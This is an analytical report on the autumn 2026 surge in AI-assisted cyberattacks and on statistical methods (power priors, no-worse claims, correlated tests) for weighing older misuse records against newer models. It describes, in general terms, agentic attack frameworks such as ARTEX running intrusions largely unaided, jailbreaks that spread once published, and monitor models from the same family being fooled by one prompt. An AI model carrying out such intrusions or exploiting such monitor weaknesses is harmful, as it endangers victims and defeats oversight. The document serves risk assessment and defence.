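Japanese companies must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. In late October 2026 the commission released preliminary figures for the first time. The table gives figures from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), along with daily rates calculated from them.

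| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports in early October was about five times September's and fifteen times the previous year's average. Reports had been rising more slowly before then, from under 200 a month between April and June to over 200 in July. September's daily rate was already nearly three times the previous year's average, but the figures weren't public when Martin wrote on 22 September that nobody had seen a comparable rise.

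The leaks between April and mid-October affected a cumulative 260 million people. This is about twice the population of Japan because many people were affected by several leaks. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total may be larger.

Another count, cited in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026), put corporate incidents in Japan at just over 600 by early October. That was more than in all of 2025 by the same measure, but less than half the commission's total for the previous financial year. The totals depend heavily on what counts as an incident, but both counts were rising.

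### How much better detection could explain

The biggest problem with the Japanese figures is that they count reports rather than separate intrusions. Companies share suppliers, so one intrusion can affect hundreds of companies. Sim and Teo describe an attack on the cloud provider IDC Frontier that disabled services for 495 clients, and another on the supplier Arcadia that affected nearly 800 organisations, including at least 111 local governments. If each client files its own report, a single intrusion could produce most of a month's total.

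At September's pace, the commission would have received about 160 reports in the first 16 days of October. Explaining the whole rise would take around 670 extra reports from clients of shared suppliers. If a few breaches at shared suppliers had produced 500 of the 830 reports, the remaining 330 would still be about 21 a day, twice September's rate. Shared suppliers could therefore explain much of the rise, and possibly all of it if September had few breaches of this kind.

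Publicity may also have added to the total. The reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers a leak, so a company that read about the attacks in October, checked its systems and found an intrusion from July would appear in October's figures. In that case, the attacks began earlier and rose less abruptly than the table suggests.

British and American agencies face a different problem, because they have to recognise attacks that use AI before they can count them. This may have become easier. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the tool's name can appear in the traffic it produces. An investigator who finds the name there knows that AI was involved, whereas a similar attack a year earlier might have been mistaken for the work of a person with ordinary tools.

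The Japanese total covers unauthorised access by any means, so easier recognition of AI use cannot have raised it. The large increase in that total still doesn't establish that AI was responsible. *Double Trouble* reports only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI, and the experts Sim and Teo interviewed were similarly cautious. The NCSC and the FBI identify AI as the cause without giving a number. Their accounts fit the Japanese data well, but no one has published a count of AI-assisted attacks before and after September.

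Public alarm can also exceed the evidence. In mid-November, outages hit the US National Security Agency, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft Outlook, and a technical fault grounded flights across the United States. An FBI official told ABC News that ARTEX did not appear to be connected to any of these incidents. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, writes that the outages appeared to come partly from the rush to install security fixes for flaws that AI had found. Adding these incidents to the misuse record would have overstated the rise in misuse.

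Even so, better detection is unlikely to be the main explanation. People would have noticed without improved monitoring that 495 organisations had lost their online services, or that a frozen-food distributor had stopped deliveries to 1,200 business partners. Agencies in different countries also described the same kind of attack within a few weeks of one another. A real rise is very likely, but its size is uncertain everywhere, including in Japan.

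### A capability threshold, a price threshold or the spread of older capability

The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise in AI-driven attacks largely to cheap and capable open models, traders who illegally resell access to commercial models, and ready-made attack frameworks. These frameworks are programs that connect a model to security tools and let it act on the results. Developers built them for authorised testing, in which a company pays someone to attack it and report the weak points.

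That account weighs against one version of the capability-threshold explanation, in which attackers suddenly gained the skills of the newest frontier models. If they had, investigators would expect to find them using the latest models and exploiting newly discovered flaws. The security company CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that let AI make decisions. Eric Loui, an analyst there, told a conference that many of these groups were using "older models" whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

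But a model can cross a threshold without enabling new kinds of attack. Several developers set theirs at the point where a model can carry out a whole attack by itself, and by that standard something important had changed. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target, asked the model to find a way in and gave it hardly any other guidance. The model found and used a weakness within 90 minutes. The NCSC also described "an uplift in capability" from the frameworks. Cheap open models combined with a good framework may well have crossed a threshold in 2026, about a year after a frontier model did.

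A fall in the cost of attacks would explain other features of the rise. The NCSC pointed out that a forgotten password or an unprotected connection might once have gone unnoticed for years, and that attackers can now find it in minutes. Searching thousands of organisations for such mistakes was rarely worth a skilled person's time, but it becomes worthwhile when a program can do it cheaply. The experts in Sim and Teo's article thought most of the attacks in Japan and South Korea were for money. The victims included a chain of grilled-meat restaurants and a karaoke operator, which hold millions of customer records but are not obvious targets for an elite hacker.

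Price alone is a less convincing explanation for the speed of the change. A gradual fall in price leads to a sudden rise in attacks only if attacks become profitable for many attackers at about the same time. State-sponsored groups, which don't need to make a profit, also adopted ARTEX.

The spread of older capability fits the timing best. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), which draws on The Hacker News, ARTEX came out in July and attackers were misusing it within weeks. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stopped hosting it on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. By 24 November, researchers had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 90% of them after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers. The continued spread suggests that withdrawing a free tool,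 like withdrawing an open-weight model, does little once people have copied it.

A good framework still needs a capable model to run it. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models lag frontier models by four to eight months, so they would have matched the model used in the September 2025 espionage campaign between January and May 2026. ARTEX appeared in July, and the rise began in about September. Capability, price and spread may therefore have contributed in turn. A frontier model could do most of the work of an attack in 2025, open models made this cheap some months later, and a free tool then let people who could not have built one carry out attacks. The dates fit this explanation, but it is so far only plausible.

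Researchers could test whether the spread of tools or the improvement in open models matters more by running the same framework with open models from 2025 and 2026 against the same simulated networks. If the 2025 models did almost as well, the spread of tools would be the better explanation. If they usually failed, the improvement in open models would matter more.

News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributes the attacks to AI's command of Japanese, which removed a language barrier that had long protected local companies from foreign hackers. This may be part of the reason Japan suffered so much. But this rival explanation deserves less weight, because models could write good Japanese well before October 2026 and English-speaking countries never had such a barrier.

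The other possibility is that defenders' work helped attackers. A security fix protects only those who install it, and it shows attackers where to look in systems that haven't been updated. Record numbers of fixes would therefore have given attackers far more known flaws to try, even without access to a model as strong as Mythos Preview. The NCSC's finding that attackers relied on known weaknesses is consistent with this, though nobody has shown how many of the autumn's attacks used flaws disclosed that year.

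It is also unclear whether the rise came from new attackers or from existing ones doing more. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that amateurs could now easily break into systems, but the NCSC thought that the tools these AI agents use offer nothing that a typical attacker lacked before. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup. This matters for forecasting because the number of professional attackers is limited, while far more amateurs could start carrying out attacks.

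### What the record and the tests would have predicted

Someone predicting in June 2026 how AI would be used in cyberattacks that autumn could have relied on the misuse record or on tests of what frontier models could do.

| | Prediction from the record | Prediction from capability tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | Steady, or rising slowly | A large rise | A marked rise in Britain, and five times September's daily reports in Japan |
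| Timing | No particular date | Soon after models could run attacks | About a year after the first such campaign |
| Models | Those already in use | The most capable | Often older or cheap open models |
| Methods | Known flaws, stolen passwords, deception | Newly discovered flaws | Known weaknesses |
| Useful defences | Standard security practice | New, AI-based ones | Standard practice, which would have stopped nearly all the attacks the NCSC saw |

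The person relying on the record would have badly underestimated the number of attacks. Japan's monthly totals had been under 200. Even if they had allowed for a doubling to 400 by October, they would have expected about 206 reports in the first 16 days of that month, a quarter of the actual figure. But they would have correctly predicted how attackers would get in and which defences would work. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that defences outside the model remain useful when the model changes.

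Those defences were often missing, however, and this may be partly because the preceding years were quiet. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap", Horne said when he launched the review. Organisations kept outdated systems running because nothing bad had happened to them. In many cases this was because no attacker had found the time to look, and that protection disappeared when looking took little time.

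Someone relying on capability tests would have been right about the direction, but their accuracy on timing would have depended on which tests they trusted. Someone who read about the espionage campaign in November 2025 and expected a surge by the spring would have been wrong for months, and by August 2026 would have seemed to have raised another false alarm. The Five Eyes forecast of "months" was more accurate, since the rise began about three months after their warning. That is only one success, and it would be unwise to judge the method by its most accurate warning.

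Tests of frontier models also directed attention to the wrong models. To predict the autumn's attacks, forecasters needed to know what open models could do, whether someone had packaged them into a usable tool, and how many easy targets remained. The misuse record could have shown how many easy targets remained and, once people began misusing ARTEX in August, perhaps hinted that a usable tool existed.

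The most recent frontier models may not yet have had much effect on the record. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two new OpenAI models had passed UK AISI's hardest test of network attacks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency expects open models to reach similar capability during 2027. If the pattern of 2025 and 2026 repeats, the harm from that capability would appear in breach reports some time after that, and a few quiet months before then would be poor evidence that the new models are harmless.

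Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis, that trouble becomes visible while the harm is still small, fits the episode fairly well. The autumn's attacks caused outages and very large leaks and damaged suppliers of emergency alerts, but they caused no known catastrophe, and they gave governments reason to act. The attacks were visible partly because the frameworks are clumsy and generate so much activity that defenders can easily spot them. The NCSC warned that this may change if developers of future frameworks make stealth a priority.

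## When records from different generations may be pooled

Anyone who forecast attacks in autumn 2026 from earlier ones had to decide which months to count. In Japan, September's daily rate of breach reports was about twice the average since April 2025, so a forecast based on September alone would have been about twice as high as one based on the whole period, though still far too low. A developer with several years of misuse records from old models and a few months from a new one faces the same choice. In statistics, pooling means combining such records into one estimate, and the hard part is deciding how much the older ones should count.

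### Full, zero and partial pooling

Full pooling means treating every year of every generation's record as evidence about one shared rate of harm. Zero pooling means counting only the new model's own record. Partial pooling covers everything in between. The analyst either gives the older records less weight or treats the generations as different but related.

Generations count as related if they are exchangeable, meaning that an analyst has no reason, before seeing their records, to expect one to be more harmful than another. Suppose an analyst knows four models only by random code names, and three turn out to be harmless. Those three results are evidence about the fourth. If the analyst began by treating every share of harmful models, from none to all, as equally likely, the chance that the next model is harmful is 1/(k + 2) after k harmless ones. That chance falls from 50% with no record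 to 20% after three harmless models.

Then the analyst learns that the models came out in order of capability and that the fourth is by far the strongest. The 20% no longer applies, because the analyst now has a reason to treat the fourth model differently from the rest. The earlier records are weak evidence about a much stronger model, just as hanging 10, 20 and 30 kilograms from a rope shows something about whether it will hold 40 but very little about whether it will hold 300.

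The nuclear industry has used a formal version of partial pooling for safety systems. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-stage model in which each system's failure rate is a random draw from a common distribution. Analysts use the records of old systems to estimate that distribution, and from it the failure rate to expect of a new system. The paper identifies two drawbacks. The analyst has to assign a probability to every shape the distribution might have, which few people can do honestly, and the systems have to be truly alike, which is hard to demonstrate for software.

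Analysts can sometimes make records from different generations comparable by matching the models on the factors that differ. For biological misuse, Anthropic's advanced trial found little difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If their safeguards were also similar, the case for pooling their records is stronger than for pooling either model's record with GPT-4's.

### The power prior

The power prior, which the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, puts a number on partial pooling. Medical researchers use it to borrow patients from past trials when they cannot recruit enough new ones. The analyst applies Bayes' theorem as usual, but first raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, the discount weight:

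posterior ∝ prior × (likelihood of old data)^weight × likelihood of new data

The old data count in full at a weight of 1 and are excluded at a weight of 0, because their likelihood then equals 1 for every possible rate of harm.

If rare harmful events occur at a rate of λ a year, the chance of three years without one is e^(−3λ). To give an earlier model's record a weight w, we raise this probability to the power w. The result, e^(−3wλ), is the chance of 3w years without an event. A weight of 0.1 therefore makes three years of the earlier record count as about three and a half months. The effective exposure is this reduced length plus the length of the new model's own record.

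Suppose the old models had three quiet years and the new one has had three quiet months. The analyst starts with a gamma prior, a common choice for an unknown rate. This one, Gamma(1,1), has a mean of one event a year and carries as much weight as one quiet year of data. The expected rate is then 1/(1 + effective exposure).

| Weight of the old record | Effective exposure | Expected events per year | Chance of at least one event in the next year |
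|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 years | 0.24 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 years | 0.65 | 39% |
| 0 | 0.25 years | 0.80 | 44% |

The same two quiet records can thus support an estimate of one event in about four years or one in fifteen months.

The estimate also depends on the prior. A prior average of one catastrophe a year is very pessimistic. An analyst who starts from an average of one in ten years, using a Gamma(1,10) prior, gets 0.075 a year at full weight and 0.098 at zero weight. The weight makes less difference here because three years of records, even fully counted, provide little evidence about the rate of such a rare event.

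### Why the old record cannot supply the weight

The three quiet years don't indicate which row of the table is right, because nobody was using the new model at the time. They would have looked the same whether the new model was as dangerous as the old ones or a hundred times more so.

A few quiet months from the new model are weak evidence of how much weight the old record deserves. In the example, three months without a harmful event had a 94% chance at a weight of 1 and an 80% chance at a weight of 0. If the analyst starts by treating all weights as equally likely, those months raise the average weight only from 0.50 to 0.51. One harmful event in that time would be much stronger evidence that the old record was misleading, since it is about three times as likely at a weight of 0 as at a weight of 1.

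Even plentiful data leave the weight uncertain. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023), in *Power priors for replication studies*, applied the method to a psychology experiment with 1,577 participants that another laboratory had repeated. Both teams estimated the same effect, 0.21, yet the 95% interval for the weight ran from 0.12 to 1, so the data were consistent with both heavy discounting and full pooling. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows more generally that even nearly identical results don't lead to full pooling when the analyst estimates the weight from the data. According to *ANPP* (2024), any difference between old and new data drives the estimated weight to zero as the data accumulate.

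So analysts have to choose the weight, or at least a range for it, on other grounds. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) calls this choice the method's "open question", more than 25 years after the method was introduced. For AI models, analysts would base the choice on capability tests, the design of the safeguards and what investigators know about attackers. They can give each older generation its own weight, as in some of the methods that *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) reviews, and let the weights shrink with age.

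A fixed weight does not express the worry about a capability threshold well, though. The old record may deserve nearly full weight if the new model is below the threshold and almost none if it is above, so a weight of 0.3 fits neither case. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* (Bennett, White and colleagues, 2021) discusses an alternative, the robust mixture prior, in which the analyst states a probability that the new situation differs systematically from the old one.

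If that probability is 50%, the mixture gives an estimate of 0.49 events a year after three months without an event, the same as a power prior with a weight of 0.26. If an event occurs in those months, the mixture gives a higher estimate than the power prior, 1.31 a year compared with 0.99, because the event makes it more likely that the old record never applied. The mixture seems better for misuse because the analyst has to state how likely the new model is to be past the threshold, which is what people disagree about.

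### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Engineers have for years studied a similar problem, which arises when a nuclear plant replaces the software that shuts down its reactor in an emergency. The old software has a long and nearly faultless record, the new software is supposed to be better, and the operator wants to count the old record as evidence that the new software is safe. This argument depends on a "no-worse claim", meaning a claim, made with a stated level of confidence, that the new system is at least as safe as the old one.

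Littlewood and colleagues calculated how much such a claim is worth using conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend and then accept the worst result consistent with them. Let p be the old system's known probability of failing when it has to act, and let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse.

1. With probability c the claim is true. The new system then fails with a probability of at most p.
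2. With probability 1 − c the claim is false. The new system is then worse than the old one, and nothing limits how much worse, so it might fail every time.

The expected failure probability is therefore at most c × p + (1 − c) × 1, which simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)c. If the old system fails once in 10,000 times (p = 0.0001) and confidence is 90% (c = 0.9), the bound is about 0.1, a thousand times the old system's failure rate.

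| Old system's failure probability | Bound at 90% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence | Bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.0011 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |

The bound depends much more on confidence in the claim than on the old system's record. At 90% confidence, the bound is 0.109 if the old system fails once in a hundred times and 0.100 if it never fails. Raising the confidence to 99% cuts the bound to about a fifth of its value in the first case and a tenth in the second.

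This is a worst case in which the assessor knows nothing else about the new system. Few engineers would install a reactor shutdown system that they thought might fail every time. Strigini (2025), one of the researchers behind the bound, gave a milder example at a workshop. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the chance of an accident on each mission is one in 10 million, and gives the other 10% to a chance of one in 100. The average is 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in 1,000, and almost all of it still comes from the assessor's 10% doubt.

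Strigini's remedy is to look for backup claims, facts that would limit the risk even if the main claim were wrong. If other evidence showed that the fallback figure was one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the average would drop to about one in 100,000. In a misuse assessment, the difficulty of obtaining dangerous materials would still limit biological attacks even if a developer's filters turned out to be useless.

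### What new tests and a longer old record add

A few tests of the new system without a failure can greatly lower the upper bound on its probability of failure. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 times and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The bound starts at 0.11. After ten tests without a failure it falls to about 0.005, because a system that nearly always fails would almost certainly have failed at least one of them. After 1,000 such tests it is about 0.001. It stays there however many more tests the new system passes, because the assessor has said only that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 times, and the most cautious reading is that both systems fail exactly that often.

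In each of these tests, the system had to act and could have failed. A day when nobody tried to misuse a model is not a comparable test. Ten serious attempts by capable people to get past the safeguards would be closer.

Littlewood and colleagues show that starting from the old system's range of likely failure rates and then updating on the new system's tests is too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is better. The new system can be better by being mediocre in cases where the old one would have been terrible. Tests soon expose a terrible system, but a mediocre one can pass many of them, so a clean run is less reassuring than it seems. In one of their examples, the worst case after 100,000 clean tests is 26 failures per million, whereas starting from the old system's range gives about 9.

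A longer safe record for the old system can even lower confidence in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculated the least confidence that an assessor could have in a changed self-driving vehicle. This minimum rose as the old version completed more trips safely, then began to fall after about 500 million trips, because "no worse than the old version" becomes a harder standard to meet as the old version looks better. If the old version is extremely safe, the new one can be worse than both the old version and what the assessor requires.

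The problem disappears under the stronger claim that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. Confidence in the new version then rises steadily as the old version's safe record grows. But if the new version is untested, even an unlimited record of safe trips by the old one can raise the guaranteed confidence only as far as the assessor's confidence in the claim. For an assessor who is 90% sure of the claim, the limit is 90%.

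### Evidence for a no-worse claim

Since the claim matters more than the record, assessors need to know what can support it. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, avoids the problem by accepting past experience only for an identical system in identical use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider that too strict, because a small change rarely ruins a system. They describe six situations in which engineers can argue that a change was for the better. They had vehicles and nuclear plants in mind, but the situations have rough equivalents in misuse. (The table combines two kinds of stress test.)

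| Situation in engineering | Rough equivalent for misuse | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A new system built with better methods | A new model trained and tested under stricter procedures | A good process sometimes has a bad result |
| The old system with known faults repaired | The same model after the developer blocks a known jailbreak | The repair may create a new weakness |
| The old system with an independent safety monitor added | The same model with an extra filter | The filter may interfere with other protections |
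| Tests that are harsher than real use | Attacks on the same model by skilled testers | The testers may try the wrong things |
| The same system in a milder environment | The same model, offered only to vetted customers | The vetting may miss someone |

The case for pooling records is strongest when the new system is the old one with an extra monitor. If the monitor can only stop the system and never override another protection, the new system fails only in situations where the old one would also have failed. This is true however reliable the old system was, as the stronger claim requires. A developer who adds a filter to a model already in use is in much the same position, and can give the model's earlier record close to full weight.

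A new generation of models fits only the first row, because in every other row the underlying system is the same before and after the change. Better methods support a claim about their products in general, but any one product may be an exception. A more capable model is also more useful to attackers who get through, so better procedures have to offset that added risk before the new model is even as safe as the old one.

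### A vehicle that changes season

The most recent calculation of how much old evidence is worth comes from research on self-driving vehicles. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) object to either reusing an old record in full or throwing it away. Their example is a vehicle that has driven safely in a city through autumn and winter and is about to drive there in spring and summer. Its record consists of scenarios, which are short stretches of traffic that the vehicle either handles or fails to handle.

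The assessor wants to show that the vehicle fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. Before looking at the record, the assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate in each season is no more than one in 10,000, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The second belief has some support because difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. These numbers are inputs to a worked example, not measurements from a real fleet.

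With those inputs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones, so each old scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a new one. That rate falls as the winter record grows. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios, and it levels off beyond that. The limit depends on the assessor's initial beliefs, so a longer winter record cannot raise it.

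Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues changed only the season and left changes to the vehicle itself for later work. The closest AI equivalent is a developer offering the same model in a new country. If the figure is an eighth for an unchanged vehicle in easier weather, a developer would need a strong justification for using the same figure for a clearly more capable model. Different initial beliefs would give a different figure.

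### Step-by-step reuse

More modestly, a record without incidents can justify a limited amount of further use. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think this explains how aircraft certification really works. The aircraft of one type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in their lifetime, but test pilots may have made only about 1,000 before the type enters service. Those test flights are far too few to show that the software will never cause a disaster, but together with confidence from careful development, they may be enough to justify flying a few aircraft for the first six months. If those months are safe, they support flying a larger fleet for the next six.

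Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, quantify this for self-driving vehicles. If a regulator wants a 95% chance of no accidents and starts out 92% confident that the vehicle has no dangerous faults, any period of safe operation justifies a further period five times as long. With a fixed number of vehicles, two safe months would justify ten more.

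How much further time a safe period covers depends heavily on the initial confidence. If that confidence is 82% instead of 92%, a safe period covers only another period of equal length, and if it is 50%, only one a fifth as long.

These periods measure total use, which accumulates faster as a fleet grows. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time. A fivefold allowance brings the permitted total to six times past use, which the fleet reaches after √6, or about 2.45, times the time elapsed so far. One safe year therefore covers about one and a half more years instead of five. A sudden expansion shortens the period further. In one example, five vehicles run safely for two years, which is enough to cover ten more years with the same fleet. If the factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the same record covers only ten months.

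AI companies can expand use far more abruptly. Suppose 1,000 vetted users have a model for a month and none of them causes harm. With the same fivefold allowance, that would justify 5,000 user-months. If the developer then released the model to 100 million people, they would use up the allowance in about two minutes. The general public also includes people whom the vetting was meant to keep out, so a month of public use isn't equivalent to a month of vetted use.

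Bishop and colleagues assume that the chance of failure stays the same from one trip to the next, which is certain only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes. They think this is realistic for a truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, which manufacturers keep upgrading, it may hold only between upgrades, unless the manufacturer can show that each upgrade does no harm. Under their method, a single accident also erases the confidence built up during the safe period.

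OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 resembled this procedure, except that after each quiet interval OpenAI released a larger model instead of widening access to the same one. At every step, it was therefore relying on a no-worse claim, or at least a claim that the next model was not much worse. A developer who wanted to follow the engineers more closely would keep the model fixed and widen access in stages, starting over with each new generation.

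### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after its ignition sequence began. The cause was software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement was practically the same on both rockets. One of its functions aligned the instruments before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this made it possible to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers kept the function, presumably because they saw no point in changing software that worked.

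The function calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it in a space too small for very large values. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four but left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or well within the margin. That was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, so the number overflowed and the unit shut itself down. The backup had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier because it ran identical software.

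More successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the fault, because the number could not reach the limit on that rocket's path. Giving the Ariane 4 record a weight of even 0.1 would have been a serious mistake, because the right weight for this fault was zero. The misuse record of models below a capability threshold may be uninformative about models above it for the same reason.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's planned flight path would have exposed the fault, but the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification. They had also dropped a plan to include the real unit in the full-system simulations, partly because they considered it already qualified. The board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. The equivalent for AI is to test the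 new model, with its own safeguards, on the tasks attackers would want it for, whatever its predecessors' record.

Some developers use one AI model to check the output of another. If both models come from the same family, a prompt that fools one may also fool the other, in which case the check adds less protection than the developer expects.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these calculations treat each test or trip as independent, like rolls of a die. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens if the assessor doubts this. Using a nuclear plant's protection system as their example, they found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because poor software can be very likely to pass a long series of tests that are not independent. A companion analysis,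 *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), found that the assumption made little or no difference in some situations, but that in others its effect was "simply too great to ignore".

Misuse attempts are probably not independent of one another. Suppose 1,000 people try to get past a model's safeguards and all fail. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, there would be only a 0.7% chance of that result, so the true success rate is almost certainly lower. But if the 1,000 people were copying ten methods from the same forum, the developer has seen only ten separate tests. At a 0.5% success rate, there is a 95% chance that all ten would fail, so the developer has learned almost nothing about whether the true rate is lower.

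The first person to find a universal jailbreak can publish it, and then nearly all of the next 1,000 attempts may work. Attackers also study what failed, try something else, and choose when to attack. A more useful model may attract people who are more skilled and patient than those who tested the old one, so an unchanged filter can do worse against the new model's users.

Independence could also fail in the developer's favour. If the 1,000 attempts were all different because each attacker had learned from earlier failures, they would be a harder test than 1,000 random ones. To tell these situations apart, the developer has to know who tried and how, which can't be learned from a bare count of incidents. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a comparable gap in the records of self-driving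 cars. Their example is a monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes, and whose mistakes may be logged without separating needless interventions from missed dangers. They found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A misuse filter makes the same two kinds of mistake, so four errors in 50,000 decisions may mean that it blocked four legitimate requests or that it allowed four harmful ones.

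### Pooling part by part

A rise in capability makes it harder to claim that a new model is no worse than the old one, so safeguards or outside defences have to support that claim. In the earlier example of an imaginary model and its successor, the old model causes 0.4 harmful events a year. The new one would also cause 0.4 if its safeguards were better, but 4 if they were the same. A developer who is 90% sure that the safeguards are better should expect 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 4, or 0.76 events a year, nearly twice the old figure. A developer who is only 50% sure should expect 2.2. Better tests of the new safeguards could change these estimates much more than additional quiet years with the old model would.

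An analyst can also pool each factor behind the rate of harm separately, rather than choosing a single weight for the whole record. The old record would get a high weight for outside defences that are still in place, a weight near zero for how much the old model helped attackers, and a weight in between for safeguards that the developer has reused.

The number of attempts is the hardest factor to judge, because the cost of an attempt can change within weeks. An analyst working before the autumn of 2026 could have pooled the records of attackers' methods and of defences, but estimated the number of attacks afresh from the price and availability of tools. The analyst would then at least have known that the uncertainty was in the number of attacks.

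If a developer lets people download a model that has so far run behind filters, the misuse record of a different open-weight model with similar test scores may be a better guide than the model's own. Attackers have already had the chance to use that other model without filters.

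## How fast a misuse record goes out of date

Analysts who use the power prior can give a record less weight as it ages, but they must first decide how to measure age. The obvious measure is calendar time, but they could instead use capability distance, which is how much higher the new model scores than the old one on the same tests of harmful skills.

Time and capability give different measures of how out of date a misuse record is, because models don't improve at a steady pace. According to *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a test of hacking skills by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Judged by capability, then, GPT-5.5's misuse record is a fair guide to Sol. The step from Sol to GPT-6 Astra also took a few months, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates on simulated attacks of 27%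 for Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. By the same measure, Sol's record is a poor guide to the newer model.

The problem with capability distance is that it depends on the test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, uses a scale on which a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task. By a rough conversion to this scale, the rise from 27% to 59% is about 240 points. On Irregular's tests with real software and hardware, the same two models are about 150 points apart on medium challenges (15% against 30%) and about 410 apart on easy ones (14% against 63%). An analyst therefore has to choose the test that best matches the misuse in question.

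### Halving the weight with each generation

Suppose a new generation of models arrives every six months and halves the weight of all earlier records. When the newest generation has been in use for six months, its record counts as six months, the previous record as three months, the one before that as six weeks, and so on. Adding more generations brings the total closer to one year but never past it.

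The table shows how this affects a series of quiet years. It starts from the same pessimistic assumption as before, an average of one harmful event a year.

| Length of the quiet record | Effective exposure with halving | Expected events per year with halving | Expected events per year at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.50 years | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 year | 0.75 years | 0.57 | 0.50 |
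| 2 years | 0.94 years | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 5 years | 1.00 years | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 10 years | 1.00 years | 0.50 | 0.09 |

After two years, the record provides 94% of the exposure it can ever provide, so eight more years without an incident barely change the estimate. The maximum falls to six months of exposure on the day a developer releases a new model, because that model has no record of its own and every earlier record has just lost half its weight.

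In general, if generations last *g* years and a record keeps a share *w* of its weight at each step, effective exposure can never exceed *g*/(1 − *w*). To be 95% confident that catastrophes happen less than once in ten years, an analyst with no other evidence needs about 30 years without a catastrophe, counted at full weight. With six-month generations, effective exposure can reach 30 years only if each record keeps more than 98% of its weight at every step. The public has had language models for far less than 30 years, so the record could not yet support that claim even with no discount.

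The ceiling is lower still when the record is measured by use instead of time. If use doubles with each generation, the older records cover less use to begin with, and the ceiling drops from twelve months to eight months of use at the current level.

### Reasons for a slower or faster rate

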